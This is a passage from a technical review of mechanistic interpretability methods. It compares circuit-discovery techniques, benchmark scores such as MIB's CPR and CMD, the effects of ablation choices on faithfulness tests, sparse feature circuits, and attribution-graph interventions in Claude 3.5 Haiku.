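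This variation sets a noise ceiling on comparisons between methods. Suppose methods A and B each produce a ranking from a separate sample of prompts. If their sampling errors are independent, the expected correlation is roughly

correlation between A and B = true correlation × √(A's correlation with itself × B's correlation with itself)

where "with itself" means across two samples of prompts. If both self-correlations are 0.6, then A and B will correlate at only about 0.6 even if they measure exactly the same thing. Jaccard overlap doesn't follow this formula, but the same reasoning applies. An overlap of 0.5 between two methods would be close to the best one could expect if each overlapped with itself by only 0.56.

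The ceiling doesn't apply when both methods use the same prompts, because they share the sampling error. Two programs that compute the same score will agree perfectly on one dataset, even if their circuits change a lot on the next. So high agreement on a shared dataset, as in the Llama-3.1-70B comparison, doesn't show that either method would produce a similar list from a new sample.

Li and Subramani also ran both methods on the same examples, so sampling can't explain the correlation of 0.36 between the methods' scores. Sampling doesn't seem to explain the low overlap between their component circuits either. A typical EAP-IG circuit for one example shares 89% of its components with the task circuit, and a typical RelP circuit shares 78%. The overlap of 0.23 between the two methods' circuits means that they share only 37% of their components if they are equal in size. Each method is thus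 much more consistent with itself than with the other. For neurons, each method's circuits vary so much across examples that the choice of prompts could explain more of the disagreement.

Méloux and colleagues also varied the settings of gradient methods in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, and some of the resulting circuits hardly overlapped. On the indirect object task, a circuit of nine connections and another of six shared only one. However, both circuits gave a different prediction from the full model on 69% of prompts. Five of the seven settings produced circuits of 3 to 12 connections with this same error rate. The few selected connections may have barely affected the output, so their low overlap is weak evidence that the model has several mechanisms for the task.

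### Networks with known circuits

To find out which of two disagreeing methods is right, researchers need a network whose circuit they already know. Tracr is a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, so the programmer knows what every part does. InterpBench is a collection of small transformers with known circuits, many of which are based on Tracr programs.

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) combines a test on InterpBench with tests on four ordinary language models, whose circuits nobody knows in full. For the ordinary models, it builds circuits of increasing size from each method's scores and measures each circuit's faithfulness. The main metric, the circuit performance ratio (CPR), is the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size. The other metric, the circuit–model distance (CMD), is the area between that curve and a faithfulness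 of 1, so lower is better.

A CPR well above 1 means the circuits favour the right answer more strongly than the full model does, which can happen if they leave out components such as the negative name movers. On the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, the best entry in the table below has a CPR of 2.43 and a CMD of 0.03. If faithfulness averages 2.43, its average distance from 1 is at least 1.43, so the two scores can't come from the same circuits. The connections that are best for producing the right answer therefore differ from those that are best for imitating the model.

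*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports results from an open competition on this benchmark. The table gives the score for recovering the known InterpBench circuit and the CPR on the three model-task combinations that every team had to enter. A random ranking scored 0.44 on circuit recovery. Higher is better for both measures.

| Method | Known circuit | GPT-2 small, indirect object | Qwen2.5-0.5B, indirect object | Qwen2.5-0.5B, multiple choice | Average CPR |
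|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact patching of connections | – | 2.30 | 1.21 | 0.85 | 1.45 |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.73 | 1.20 | 0.26 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| EAP-IG, prompt interpolated | 0.71 | 1.85 | 1.63 | 1.16 | 1.55 |
| EAP-IG, activations interpolated | 0.81 | 1.82 | 1.63 | 0.77 | 1.41 |
| Average of the three gradient methods | – | 2.11 | 1.88 | 0.79 | 1.59 |
| Edge pruning started from EAP-IG | – | 2.37 | 1.71 | 1.16 | 1.75 |
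| Average of all three and edge pruning | – | 2.43 | 1.88 | 1.19 | 1.83 |

Interpolating the prompt gave a higher CPR than plain edge attribution patching on all 11 combinations of model and task in the benchmark, but scored slightly lower on the known circuit, 0.71 against 0.73. That difference may mean nothing, since it comes from one artificial network, but the method's clear advantage in CPR evidently didn't make it better at finding the right parts. The mismatch is larger for a version of edge attribution patching that uses average activations, which scored 0.78 on the known circuit but had a lower CPR than the plain version on nine of the 11 combinations.

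Exact patching scored higher than all three gradient methods in GPT-2 small. But EAP-IG with an interpolated prompt scored higher than exact patching on both Qwen tasks, even though researchers designed gradient methods to approximate exact patching. This may be because a circuit test replaces many components at once, whereas exact patching scores each connection with everything else intact. EAP-IG scores come from a joint path, so they include some of the interactions that affect the test. If this is the reason, EAP-IG scores that differ from exact patching aren't necessarily mistakes when building a circuit.

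*Matryoshka Attribution* directly optimises circuits for this kind of joint change. At each training step, the method chooses a random circuit size, sets the lower-ranked components mostly to their corrupted values, and adjusts all the scores to improve the logit difference. The first step is closely related to an ordinary gradient score, and later steps correct the scores for how components work together. By September 2026 the method led the benchmark with an average CPR of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the next entry. This is a strong result for finding components that promote the right answer, but circuits with several times the full model's logit difference are not close copies of the model.

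### Combining methods

If different methods make independent mistakes, averaging their scores should cancel some of those mistakes. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (Mondorf, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this in the competition by averaging the scores from edge attribution patching and the two versions of EAP-IG. On the indirect object task, the average beat all three methods in both models, including Qwen2.5, where plain edge attribution patching scored only 0.26 and might have dragged the average down. On the multiple-choice task, the average scored 0.79, far below the 1.16 of the best single method.

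The gains and the loss nearly cancelled out over the three combinations. Mondorf and colleagues report 1.59 for both their average and EAP-IG with an interpolated prompt. Arad and colleagues report slightly lower figures for EAP-IG, which would leave a gain of about 0.05. All three methods depend on gradients and the same prompt pairs, so averaging can't remove errors that come from either.

Adding edge pruning increased CPR more. Edge pruning learns which connections it can replace with corrupted values while preserving the model's behaviour, so it evaluates many changes together. Mondorf and colleagues started it from EAP-IG's scores and trained it for 1,000 steps, which raised the average CPR to 1.75. Averaging its scores with those of the three gradient methods raised the average CPR to 1.83. However, they chose the edge pruning settings to optimise CPR and CMD on validation data, so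 some of the gain may come from tuning to the benchmark rather than from combining different evidence. The full combination had an average CMD of 0.03, the same as EAP-IG alone.

They also tried using each connection's lowest score across methods, which roughly keeps only the connections that every method ranks highly. Both this and using the highest score did worse than using the mean. If all methods must agree, one method's error can remove a useful connection, and similar methods can still agree on a useless one.

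Another team in the competition filtered connections by stability instead. It resampled the prompts, discarded connections whose EAP-IG scores changed sign between samples, and built the circuit with a more elaborate procedure. Its average CPR on the same three combinations was 1.55, no better than EAP-IG's. Its circuits often matched the full model's behavior very closely, but on multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1-8B its CMD was 0.45, compared with 0.14 for EAP-IG.

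None of the combined methods has a score on InterpBench, so the competition shows that some combinations improve the output of the selected circuits, but not that they identify more of the right components.

### Redundancy in compiled networks

A method can score perfectly on a known circuit and still have an important error that the test misses because the network is too simple. Tracr stores each variable of a program in its own set of directions in the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. Patching a component therefore affects only the operations that use its output. The effect of the patch can depend on the rest of the network only if one of those operations also uses another value that differs between the two prompts, as when it compares two counts.

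Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured this dependence (the interaction) in all 129 Tracr programs in the InterpBench repository. In 99 of them, it was below 0.00001 for every component and every pair of inputs. In the other 30, it was zero for nearly half of the patches that changed the output.

The OR gate has an interaction of −1, so none of the 99 programs can contain an OR gate whose inputs both change between the tested prompts. Noising and denoising give the same result on these programs, and a method that misses redundant components can score as well as one that finds them. The programs can still expose some gradient errors, because a component's effect may level off as its activation grows, as in the sigmoid example, even when that effect doesn't depend on any other component.

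Vaidyanathan and colleagues conclude only that compiled benchmarks probably don't reflect the interactions in real transformers. Their count covers compiled weights, but InterpBench also contains networks trained to follow known programs, and training could introduce interactions that compilation avoids. Chen and colleagues' hand-built gates test redundancy better because they include the OR gate that edge attribution patching missed under noising.

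## How the choice of replacement value changes a circuit's test score

Researchers usually confirm a circuit in an ordinary language model with the faithfulness test on which Wang and colleagues' circuit scored 87%. They ablate everything outside the circuit and measure how much of the behaviour remains. The test typically replaces far more of the network than it keeps, so the score depends a good deal on the replacement values.

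### One circuit, many scores

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, first showed how far the scores of published circuits move with the details of the test. They compared seven earlier studies, no two of which had used the same procedure. The main choices are:

- The test can use zero, mean or resample ablation (resampling, for short).
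- The test can replace nodes or edges. A node test replaces the whole output of each head or MLP block outside the circuit, so the parts inside it can all still read one another. An edge test replaces every connection that the circuit doesn't list, even between two parts that both belong to it.
- A circuit may include a head only at certain tokens, and the test can respect this or ignore it.
- The output measure can be the logit difference, the share of right answers, or the KL divergence from the full model's output.

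Wang and colleagues tested the indirect object circuit by mean-ablating nodes, treating each token position separately and averaging over about seven sentences per template. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead, the median score rose well above 100%, although the edge version is closer to the circuit Wang and colleagues described. Scores were lower with resampling than with mean ablation, and lower when token positions were ignored than when they were kept separate. Some settings gave scores below 0%, meaning the circuit's output made the wrong name more likely than the right one.

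They don't explain why the edge test scores higher. One possibility is that in a node test, the negative name mover L10H7 can read the name movers' output and suppress the name they predict, while an edge test removes any such connection the circuit doesn't list.

The score also depends on whether the averaging comes before or after the division. If the full model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 0.5, dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 1.75/2.05, or 85%. Averaging the two prompts' percentages, 75% and 500%, gives 288%. Wang and colleagues divided the averages. Scores on single prompts varied widely, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent, so the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual sentences.

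*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) reports exact scores for several circuits under different replacement values. A score of 1 means the circuit matches the full model's average lead for the right answer.

| Task and circuit | Mean ablation | Resampling |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, traced by hand | 0.956 | 0.644 |
| Indirect object, EAP-IG | 0.987 | 0.905 |
| Indirect object, edge pruning | 1.486 | 1.002 |
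| Docstring, traced by hand | 1.017 | 0.765 |
| Docstring, ACDC | 0.729 | 0.918 |
| Docstring, EAP-IG | 0.651 | 0.842 |

Of the three docstring circuits, the hand-traced one scores closest to 1 under mean ablation and furthest from 1 under resampling. The circuits differ in size, so this isn't a fair comparison of the methods that found them, but a researcher who ran only one of these tests would trust a different circuit depending on which test it was.

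### What the replacement leaves in place

A small compiled network shows why no single replacement value is correct. At each position, it outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One connection, from the input to an attention head, supplies only each token's position. Positions are the same in every prompt, so resampling this connection changes nothing and the circuit can leave it out. Zeroing the connection removes the position information, so the circuit has to include it.

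*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* tested three search methods that used or approximated resampling, but it used the circuit required under zero ablation as the correct answer. None of the methods fully recovered that circuit. Miller and colleagues adapted the two methods that scored nodes to score edges, as ACDC already did, and compared the results with the circuit required under resampling. All three methods then recovered the circuit perfectly, so the apparent failures were partly due to the mismatch in replacement values.

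Miller and colleagues conclude that the replacement value partly defines the task. Under zero ablation, the circuit has to include everything the model needs to finish the sentence, including whatever makes it output a name at all. Mean ablation over similar sentences keeps that part working, so the circuit only has to include what the model uses to pick the right name.

Resampling can also add evidence for a wrong answer. In one task, Pythia-2.8B names which of three sports an athlete plays. Mean-ablating the whole model leaves about 33% accuracy, which is chance. Resampling it leaves 0%, because each replacement prompt is about an athlete from a different sport. The published circuit also scored 0% under resampling. The research that produced it aimed to locate where the model recalls the fact rather than to find the full circuit, so the score doesn't refute that research.

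Matched prompts can also make the test too easy, because everything the two prompts share stays in place. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that good scores were much easier to get with activation patching than with mean ablation, but that the resulting circuits were unsatisfying and less complete.

### The constant that does least damage

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, proposed replacing a component with whatever constant harms the model least. The constant a* minimises

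average over prompts of L(output with the component set to a, output of the intact model)

where L measures the difference between two output distributions. They start from the component's average activation and improve it by gradient descent.

Their reason is that a replacement can do two kinds of damage. It deletes the information about the prompt that the component was passing to later layers, and it can also insert false information, which they call spoofing. Only the damage from deletion measures how much the component matters.

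Suppose a head outputs 1 when the first name is the correct answer and −1 when the second is, and each is correct on half the prompts. The correct answer leads by 3 logits when the head's output is correct, by 1 when it is 0, and by −1 when it is wrong. Setting the output to 0 removes the signal, but the model still answers every prompt correctly. Resampling the output from random prompts gives the wrong signal half the time, so the model gets half the prompts wrong. Resampling therefore lowers accuracy while zeroing does not, even though the average logit difference is 1 in both cases.

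Li and Janson prove that no replacement chosen independently of the prompt can have a lower expected loss than a*, the best constant. A random replacement is a mixture of constants, so its expected loss is an average of theirs, which can't be lower than the best constant's. Any extra loss under zero, mean or random resample ablation must therefore come from spoofing, the false information that the replacement introduces. By this measure, spoofing accounts for most of the loss from these ablations on the indirect object task. Optimal ablation of a typical head or MLP block caused 11% as much loss as zero ablation, 33% as much as mean ablation and 18% as much as resampling.

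Small circuits also score better under optimal ablation. For indirect object circuits of 1,000 edges, the best one found with optimal ablation had 62% lower loss than the best found with mean ablation, and 88% lower than the best found with resampling. Li and Janson also report that the hand-traced circuit is close to the best for its size only under optimal ablation, and they take this as a sign that optimal ablation is the better test. That argument depends on the hand-traced circuit being nearly right, but Wang and colleagues' own greedy search found sets of heads that expose large gaps in it.

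Trained constants can also supply part of the answer themselves. On the greater-than task, a constant that favours late years would help on most prompts, whatever the start year, so a low loss could be partly due to the constants. They also depend on which parts the circuit keeps, so a researcher has to retrain them for every candidate circuit. This rules out using them with methods such as ACDC, which test thousands of candidates.

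Zhang, Geng and colleagues checked how often a circuit gives the same answer as the model on prompts the model gets wrong. Under optimal ablation, the hand-traced indirect object circuit scores 0.906 for faithfulness but reproduces only 10% of the model's errors. Under resampling, it scores 0.644 and reproduces 41%. Optimal ablation better preserves average performance but also removes more of what causes the model's errors, although resampling may reproduce some errors simply because it makes the circuit perform worse.

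### When the score prefers the worse circuit

Changes in a circuit's score from one replacement value to another would matter little if the scores still ranked circuits correctly. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether they do on 14 tasks. Four were in pretrained models: indirect object, greater-than, docstring and acronym completion. The other ten came from InterpBench.

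They gave each circuit two scores. F is its faithfulness on 100 validation prompts, the negative of the average KL divergence from the full model. Q is its behaviour on 100 other prompts, usually the share of answers that match the full model's. On the greater-than task, Q is the share of completions with a later year, whether or not the model gives the same one. F used zero, mean or resample ablation, while Q always used resampling. Two circuits of equal size, B (better) and W (worse), are misranked when

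Q(B) > Q(W) but F(W) > F(B)

Equal size matters because a larger circuit would normally preserve more behaviour. Geng and colleagues first made circuits without a search method, by replacing parts of a known circuit, from a single part up to 75% of them, with parts from outside it. The table gives the percentage of misranked pairs on two tasks, first with F based on KL divergence and then with F based on the logit difference.

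| Task and measure | Resampling | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-than, KL divergence | 4.4 | 6.2 | 53.4 |
| Greater-than, logit difference | 9.2 | 11.1 | 24.6 |
| Indirect object, KL divergence | 6.1 | 24.7 | 19.5 |
| Indirect object, logit difference | 2.9 | 8.3 | 78.7 |

With zero ablation, the KL score ranks pairs of these greater-than circuits no better than a coin toss, so it is no use for choosing between them. On the indirect object task with zero ablation, choosing the circuit with the lower logit difference would work much better than choosing the one with the higher. KL divergence does better than the logit difference in some cells and worse in others, so neither measure is the safe choice.

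Geng and colleagues then ran four discovery methods 30 times each per task and compared circuits from the same method. On the four pretrained-model tasks, the percentages of misranked pairs were:

| Method | Resampling | Mean ablation | Zero ablation | Average loss in Q under resampling (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching | 15.9 | 23.1 | 44.1 | 1.8 |
| EAP-IG | 24.4 | 46.2 | 37.6 | 1.1 |
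| ACDC | 20.6 | 25.2 | 39.9 | 0.9 |
| Learned mask over edges | 13.2 | 18.8 | 42.9 | 2.0 |

Most of the reversals behind the 13.2% to 24.4% range under resampling are tiny. Each circuit's score comes from 100 prompts with three sets of replacements, so on most tasks one answer is worth a third of a point. The median loss was 0.67 points, or two answers out of 300. Geng and colleagues set no minimum difference in Q, so in many pairs the "worse" circuit might score higher on another 100 prompts. EAP-IG's high rate fits this explanation, since its greater-than circuits average 99.7% and its indirect object circuits 98.1%, which leaves little room for their scores to differ.

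Under resampling, only 36 of the 959 reversals lost five points or more, which is 0.7% of all pairs compared. Under zero ablation the share was 9.5%, and among the edited circuits it was 21%. The strong result therefore applies to zero ablation. With resampling, a researcher will often pick the slightly worse of two similar circuits but will seldom pick a much worse one.

### Restoring the surrounding signals

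Geng and colleagues attribute misranking to context distortion, in which the retained parts of a circuit compute normally but receive replaced inputs. A circuit may then score well because it suits those inputs. This resembles the interaction between a head and the rest of the network, but at the scale of a whole circuit.

To test the explanation, they picked 100 pairs of circuits that the score misranked on both sets of prompts, each with a loss in Q of at least 0.5 points. They then restored some of the replaced connections to their values from the intact model, trying up to 50 random subsets per pair. In 96 pairs, restoring some subset corrected the ranking on the validation prompts and again on the held-out ones. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the groups of connections, typically those into a single component, was enough.

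The small restorations are better evidence than the large ones, because restoring 80% of the groups, which worked for 92 pairs, makes both circuits close to the full model. But Geng and colleagues did not test how often the same search would reverse a correct ranking. With two nearly equal circuits and 50 attempts, it might do so often. The experiment shows that the ranking depends on the surrounding signals, but not whether the restored ranking is more accurate in general.

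### A yardstick with the same distortion

This study also defines "better" by an ablation test. Q always uses resampling, which gives F with resampling an advantage over F with mean or zero ablation. The jump from 4.4% to 53.4% on the greater-than task shows that zero ablation and resampling rank circuits differently, but not which ranking is right. A study that measured Q under zero ablation might find that resampling misranks more.

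The same problem weakens the explanation for reversals under resampling, where F and Q put the circuits in the same kind of distorted context and differ only in the prompts and the output measure. KL divergence and answer agreement can rank two circuits differently without either being wrong, because a small change in the logits can flip a close answer, while a large change elsewhere may flip none. Restoring intact signals reversed the order in 49 of 50 such cases, but the order treated as correct was itself measured without those signals.

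Geng and colleagues have evidence that Q reflects the quality of a circuit. The known InterpBench circuits score 97% to 100%, and Q falls as more of a circuit is swapped out, from 99% to 48% on the indirect object task. On docstrings, however, the published circuit scores only 34%, and circuits from three of the four methods score higher on average. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that a circuit could match the model's answers without using the same mechanism.

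Answer agreement is also a poor measure of how well a circuit reproduces the model's mistakes when mistakes are rare. In a test by Zhang, Geng and colleagues, GPT-2 small chose the wrong name on 225 of 26,000 indirect object prompts, so a sample of 100 would contain about one error. With mean ablation, the hand-traced circuit agreed with the model on 99.5% of its right answers and 15% of its errors. Adding 63 head-and-position pairs to the circuit raised agreement on errors from 14% to 75% in a fresh sample and lowered agreement on right answers by only 0.4 points. The original circuit evidently omits parts that affect the answer, but omitting them would barely change an overall agreement score.

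### What a panel of tests adds

Ablating everything outside a circuit tests whether the selected parts work together, which single-part scores can't do. If the circuit passes, its parts are enough to produce the behaviour on those prompts with those replacements. The model may still use other parts in a normal run, such as a redundant input that a faithful circuit can omit. If the replacements come from the same corrupted prompts that the researcher used to find the circuit, a poor choice of prompts affects both the search for the circuit and the test of it.

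Adding more output measures to the same run is of limited help, because they all depend on the same replaced signals and can share the same error. In 8.5% of Geng and colleagues' comparisons between discovered circuits in pretrained models, KL divergence, logit difference and probability difference all gave the better score to the circuit with the lower Q.

*CircuitKIT*, a software library that Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) describe in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, runs six tests on a circuit:

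1. Patch corrupted values into everything outside the circuit.
2. Ablate everything outside it with zeros and with averages, and report each result.
3. Rerun the discovery method on new samples of prompts and compare the circuits.
4. Repeat the patching test on paraphrased prompts, prompts with an irrelevant sentence added, and other kinds of corrupted prompt.
5. Compare the circuit with random circuits of the same size and with one chosen by the size of the weights.
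6. Test it on a related task, such as indirect object sentences with more context.

It is possible to pass one of these tests and fail another. A method that always selects the same MLP blocks will pass the third test whether or not those blocks are specific to the task. The comparison with random circuits checks whether any large enough piece of the network would score as well. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) reports this comparison for a circuit of 79 heads. Under resampling, keeping only the circuit lowered the model's margin for the right label by 0.28, while keeping only a random set of similar size lowered it by 0.65, almost as much as keeping no heads (0.69). But beating random sets is easy. Makou and colleagues found 75 copying circuits that differed from one another, and every one of them beat all 100 random sets of the same size.

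None of the six tests directly checks whether every part of the circuit is needed. For a small circuit, a researcher can check this by testing every subset of its edges, since 13 edges have only 8,192 subsets. In *Circuit Condensation*, Senthil Kumar (2026) retrained models so that a behaviour ran through fewer connections, then tested every subset of edges in 19 of the resulting circuits. Eleven had no smaller subset that passed, while the other eight still passed with some edges removed. These circuits come from the retrained models, so the result doesn't directly apply to the originals.

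Results across a panel can also suggest what is wrong with a circuit. The hand-traced docstring circuit matches 77% of the model's right answers under mean ablation and 47% under resampling. In Geng and colleagues' edge test with resampling, it matches 34% of all the model's answers. The drop from 77% to 47% suggests that activations from outside the circuit can push it towards a wrong argument name. The drop to 34% suggests that the circuit may also rely on connections between its own heads that the published list leaves out. A researcher could test this by restoring those connections one at a time.

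## Feature circuits found by attribution and tested by intervention

Attention heads, MLP blocks and neurons often do several unrelated jobs, so knowing that one affects an answer may reveal little about what it contributes. Researchers therefore also build circuits from learned features, which are easier to interpret but too numerous to patch one at a time. They use gradients to choose the features, then test the resulting circuit with exact interventions.

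### Sparse feature circuits

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite an activation vector x as a sum of a few directions from a large set:

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε

Each vᵢ is a feature's fixed direction, fᵢ (zero or more) is how strongly that feature is active, b is a constant, and ε is the error, the part the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Most features are inactive on any given token. Researchers label a feature by reading the passages that activate it.

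In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) treated both the features and the errors as components. Their autoencoders for the small model Pythia-70M contain about 620,000 features in total. They estimated each component's effect with ten-step integrated gradients, kept the components whose effects exceeded a threshold, and selected connections in a similar way.

They compared estimated and exact effects on 30 prompts about subject–verb agreement. Plain attribution patching was accurate for most features but underestimated effects in the first MLP block and the early residual stream. Integrated gradients gave much closer estimates there. The results are scatter plots without error figures, so they can't be compared with the percentages that Zhang and Wang measured for heads.

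Marks and colleagues tested whole circuits on new prompts by mean-ablating everything outside them. About 100 components accounted for most of the performance in Pythia-70M, and about 500 did so in Gemma-2-2B. Neuron circuits needed roughly 1,500 and 50,000 components, respectively, to reach half the performance. The comparison favors the feature circuits because each reconstruction error counts as one component even though it is a whole vector, and removing the residual stream's errors severely reduced performance. The test also skipped the first third of each circuit, where features respond to particular words that differ between the prompts used to find the circuit and those used to test it.

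In the completeness test, ablating only a few of the circuit's components eliminated the behaviour, so the rest of the network could not fully compensate for their loss. However, the circuits that Marks and colleagues interpreted feature by feature were small, with 86 components in Pythia and 223 in Gemma, and each had a faithfulness of only 0.21.

Marks and colleagues' most convincing test used the feature labels to repair a classifier. They trained it to tell professors from nurses using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so it could rely on gender instead of profession. They judged 55 of the 67 features in the Pythia classifier's circuit irrelevant to profession and set them to zero. The table gives percent accuracy on biographies balanced for gender, where chance accuracy for gender is 50%.

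| Classifier | Pythia: profession | Pythia: gender | Gemma: profession | Gemma: gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 67.7 | 81.9 |
| Random features ablated | 61.8 | 87.5 | 67.3 | 82.3 |
| Features judged irrelevant ablated | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 | 51.5 |
| Same, then retrained on the original data | 93.1 | 52.0 | 95.0 | 52.4 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 95.0 | 50.6 |

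Random features are an easy control, since most of them are probably inactive on these biographies. A harder comparison is to ablate the 55 Pythia features that most affected gender predictions on the balanced data. This gave almost the same result (88.5% and 54.3%) as ablating the features people chose, although they had no access to the balanced labels. The test checks the feature labels as well as the size of the effects, because a wrong label on a feature with a large effect would have led people to remove the wrong feature.

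### Attribution graphs

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a related method that researchers at Anthropic applied to Claude 3.5 Haiku. They train a cross-layer transcoder, which imitates what the MLP blocks compute rather than reconstructing their activations. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and later ones.

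When these features replaced the MLP blocks in an 18-layer research model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on only half of a set of test prompts. For each prompt they study, Ameisen and colleagues therefore add back the part of the MLP outputs that the features miss, as constants, and freeze the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their original values. This local replacement model reproduces the original output exactly on that prompt.

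An attribution graph shows how features influence one another in this local model. The connection from feature s to feature t has the strength

A(s → t) = a(s) × w(s → t)

where a(s) is the activation of s and w is the combined weight of all the linear paths between them. With attention and normalisation frozen, these direct effects are exactly linear, so the gradient gives them without approximation error. The uncertainty is whether the original model computes its answer in the same way.

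The graphs also don't show why a head attends where it does. For the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku's graph connects the earlier "Sally" to the prediction "Sally" but doesn't show that the repeated "Aunt" directs attention there. A graph of the indirect object task would have the same gap, because the S-inhibition heads work by changing where the name movers attend.

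### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines how Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might first identify the state as Texas, or it might have memorised a direct association between Dallas and Austin.

In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, while features for the word "capital" activate a group that promotes naming a capital. The Texas and capital-naming groups then activate features that promote "Austin". The graph also has a direct connection from Dallas to "Austin". If the graph is right, suppressing Dallas should weaken Texas but not affect the capital-naming group, and suppressing "capital" should weaken the capital-naming group but not affect Texas.

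Lindsey and colleagues fixed their feature groups and labels before running the interventions, then tested them in the original model:

- Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas and "Austin" features but barely affected the capital-naming group. Haiku named other state capitals.
- Suppressing the "capital" features weakened the capital-naming and "Austin" features but barely affected Texas.
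- Suppressing the capital-naming group made Haiku complete the sentence with something other than a capital.

They then ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas to find features for California. When they suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and injected the California ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento". General damage to the model would be unlikely to produce the capital of the injected state, so this is strong evidence that the model can use a representation of the state to choose a capital. The experiment doesn't measure how much of the original answer came through the Texas features rather than through the shortcut.

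The method itself produces some of the other effects. The researchers calculate the changed MLP outputs for a chosen range of layers in advance and hold them fixed, so only later layers can respond freely. If feature A activates B, B activates C, and C promotes a word, suppressing A will weaken B almost automatically, because the direct connection is linear when attention is frozen. Only the changes in C and the output test the graph. In the Dallas example, the drop in the Texas features may therefore be weak evidence, but the change of answer is informative. Freezing attention also prevents the model from compensating by attending elsewhere, as the backup heads in GPT-2 small might.

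Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge two further choices that make success more likely. They usually reported the layer range with the largest effect, and they set the strength of the intervention by trial and error. In an example about acronyms, reversing the sign of one feature hardly changed the answer, so they increased the strength fivefold and then saw an effect.

Sometimes an intervention only partly has the expected effect. Haiku adds 36 and 59 using features for the final digits 6 and 9. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed those for 6, Haiku answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9. By the same logic, suppressing those for 9 should give 92, as if Haiku had added 6 to 6, but it answered 91. These results support a separate pathway for the final digit but not a precise account of how it works.

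Lindsey and colleagues judged that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They ran interventions on the cases they had chosen to present, so that figure doesn't measure how often interventions succeeded. They tested one claim on a larger sample. After finding features that seemed to represent a planned rhyme, they injected "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended the line with the injected word 70% of the time. In the poem where they varied the position of the injection, it worked only at the line break before the rhyming line.

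### How well the graphs predict interventions

Ameisen and colleagues also ablated every feature in the graph on 20 prompts, instead of testing only selected mechanisms, and recorded the effects on later features. The rank correlation between these effects and the influence calculated from the graph was 0.72. Part of this agreement is automatic, since the comparison includes direct connections. The comparison also ignores signs, so a feature that suppresses another when the graph implies activation could still count as a match.

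A broader test applied the same perturbation to the local replacement model and the original. One layer later, the two changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. Two vectors of equal length about 37 degrees apart would give these figures. The discrepancies grew considerably over later layers, especially in the size of the changes. A graph is therefore more reliable for effects on a neighbouring layer than for long chains of effects, which researchers most want to test.

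Work from 2026 extends the method but adds little evidence about larger language models. *DifFRACT* (2026) repeats the comparison of graph influence with ablation in the image generator FLUX.1 and reports fidelity similar to that of the 2025 language-model test, though the two tests differ. The graph matched the ablation results less closely for weak and moderate influences on features that process text. The paper also explains that the ablation has to be done in the original model because, in the replacement model, it would agree with the graph by definition.

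*Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026) finds that intervening on features and paths from a traced circuit changes the output probability substantially more than intervening on random ones. This is evidence that tracing selects important features, but comparisons with random sets are weak tests of the proposed steps in a circuit. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies attribution graphs to Gemma-3-4b-it, which handles images and text, and relies on human experts to derive the final circuit from each graph.

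*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes a more demanding test of rhyme planning by Hanna and Ameisen. To count as evidence of planning, features must represent the planned word before the model writes it, and they must causally affect that word. The first condition matters because steering alone could force a word into a poem without showing that the model had planned one.

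### Activations the model doesn't normally produce

All these interventions assume that the altered network still works in its usual way. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that patching can break this assumption even when every inserted value comes from a real input. Suppose a model's natural activations fill a circle of radius 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on its edge, but patching the second coordinate of (0, 1) into (1, 0) gives (1, 1), which lies outside. Injecting California features into a Dallas prompt could similarly create a combination that no text produces.

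Anthropic's experiments suppress features below zero, setting them to minus their original value. This is always unnatural, because a transcoder feature is never negative in a normal run. Injections can also be much stronger than normal. To make Haiku give a synonym instead of an antonym, Lindsey and colleagues injected features at six times their natural activation, though the answer changed at about four times. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that features need amplification because they capture only part of the model's representation. But a strong injection may also produce the answer through a different mechanism from the one the model normally uses.

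Grant and colleagues also found that three common methods, including reconstruction by sparse autoencoders, moved activations in trained models outside their natural range. This is harmless to many claims if the change does not affect later layers. For example, if W is the next weight matrix and Wv = 0, adding v to the activation h changes nothing, because W(h + v) = Wh. A departure is harmful if it activates a pathway that is inactive on natural inputs and the researcher attributes the result to the usual pathway.

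The invented example is a small network with inputs h₁ to h₄ and three hidden units. A positive total means class A. The intervention subtracts the average B activation from the average A activation and adds the result to each B activation, a common way to steer a model.

| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
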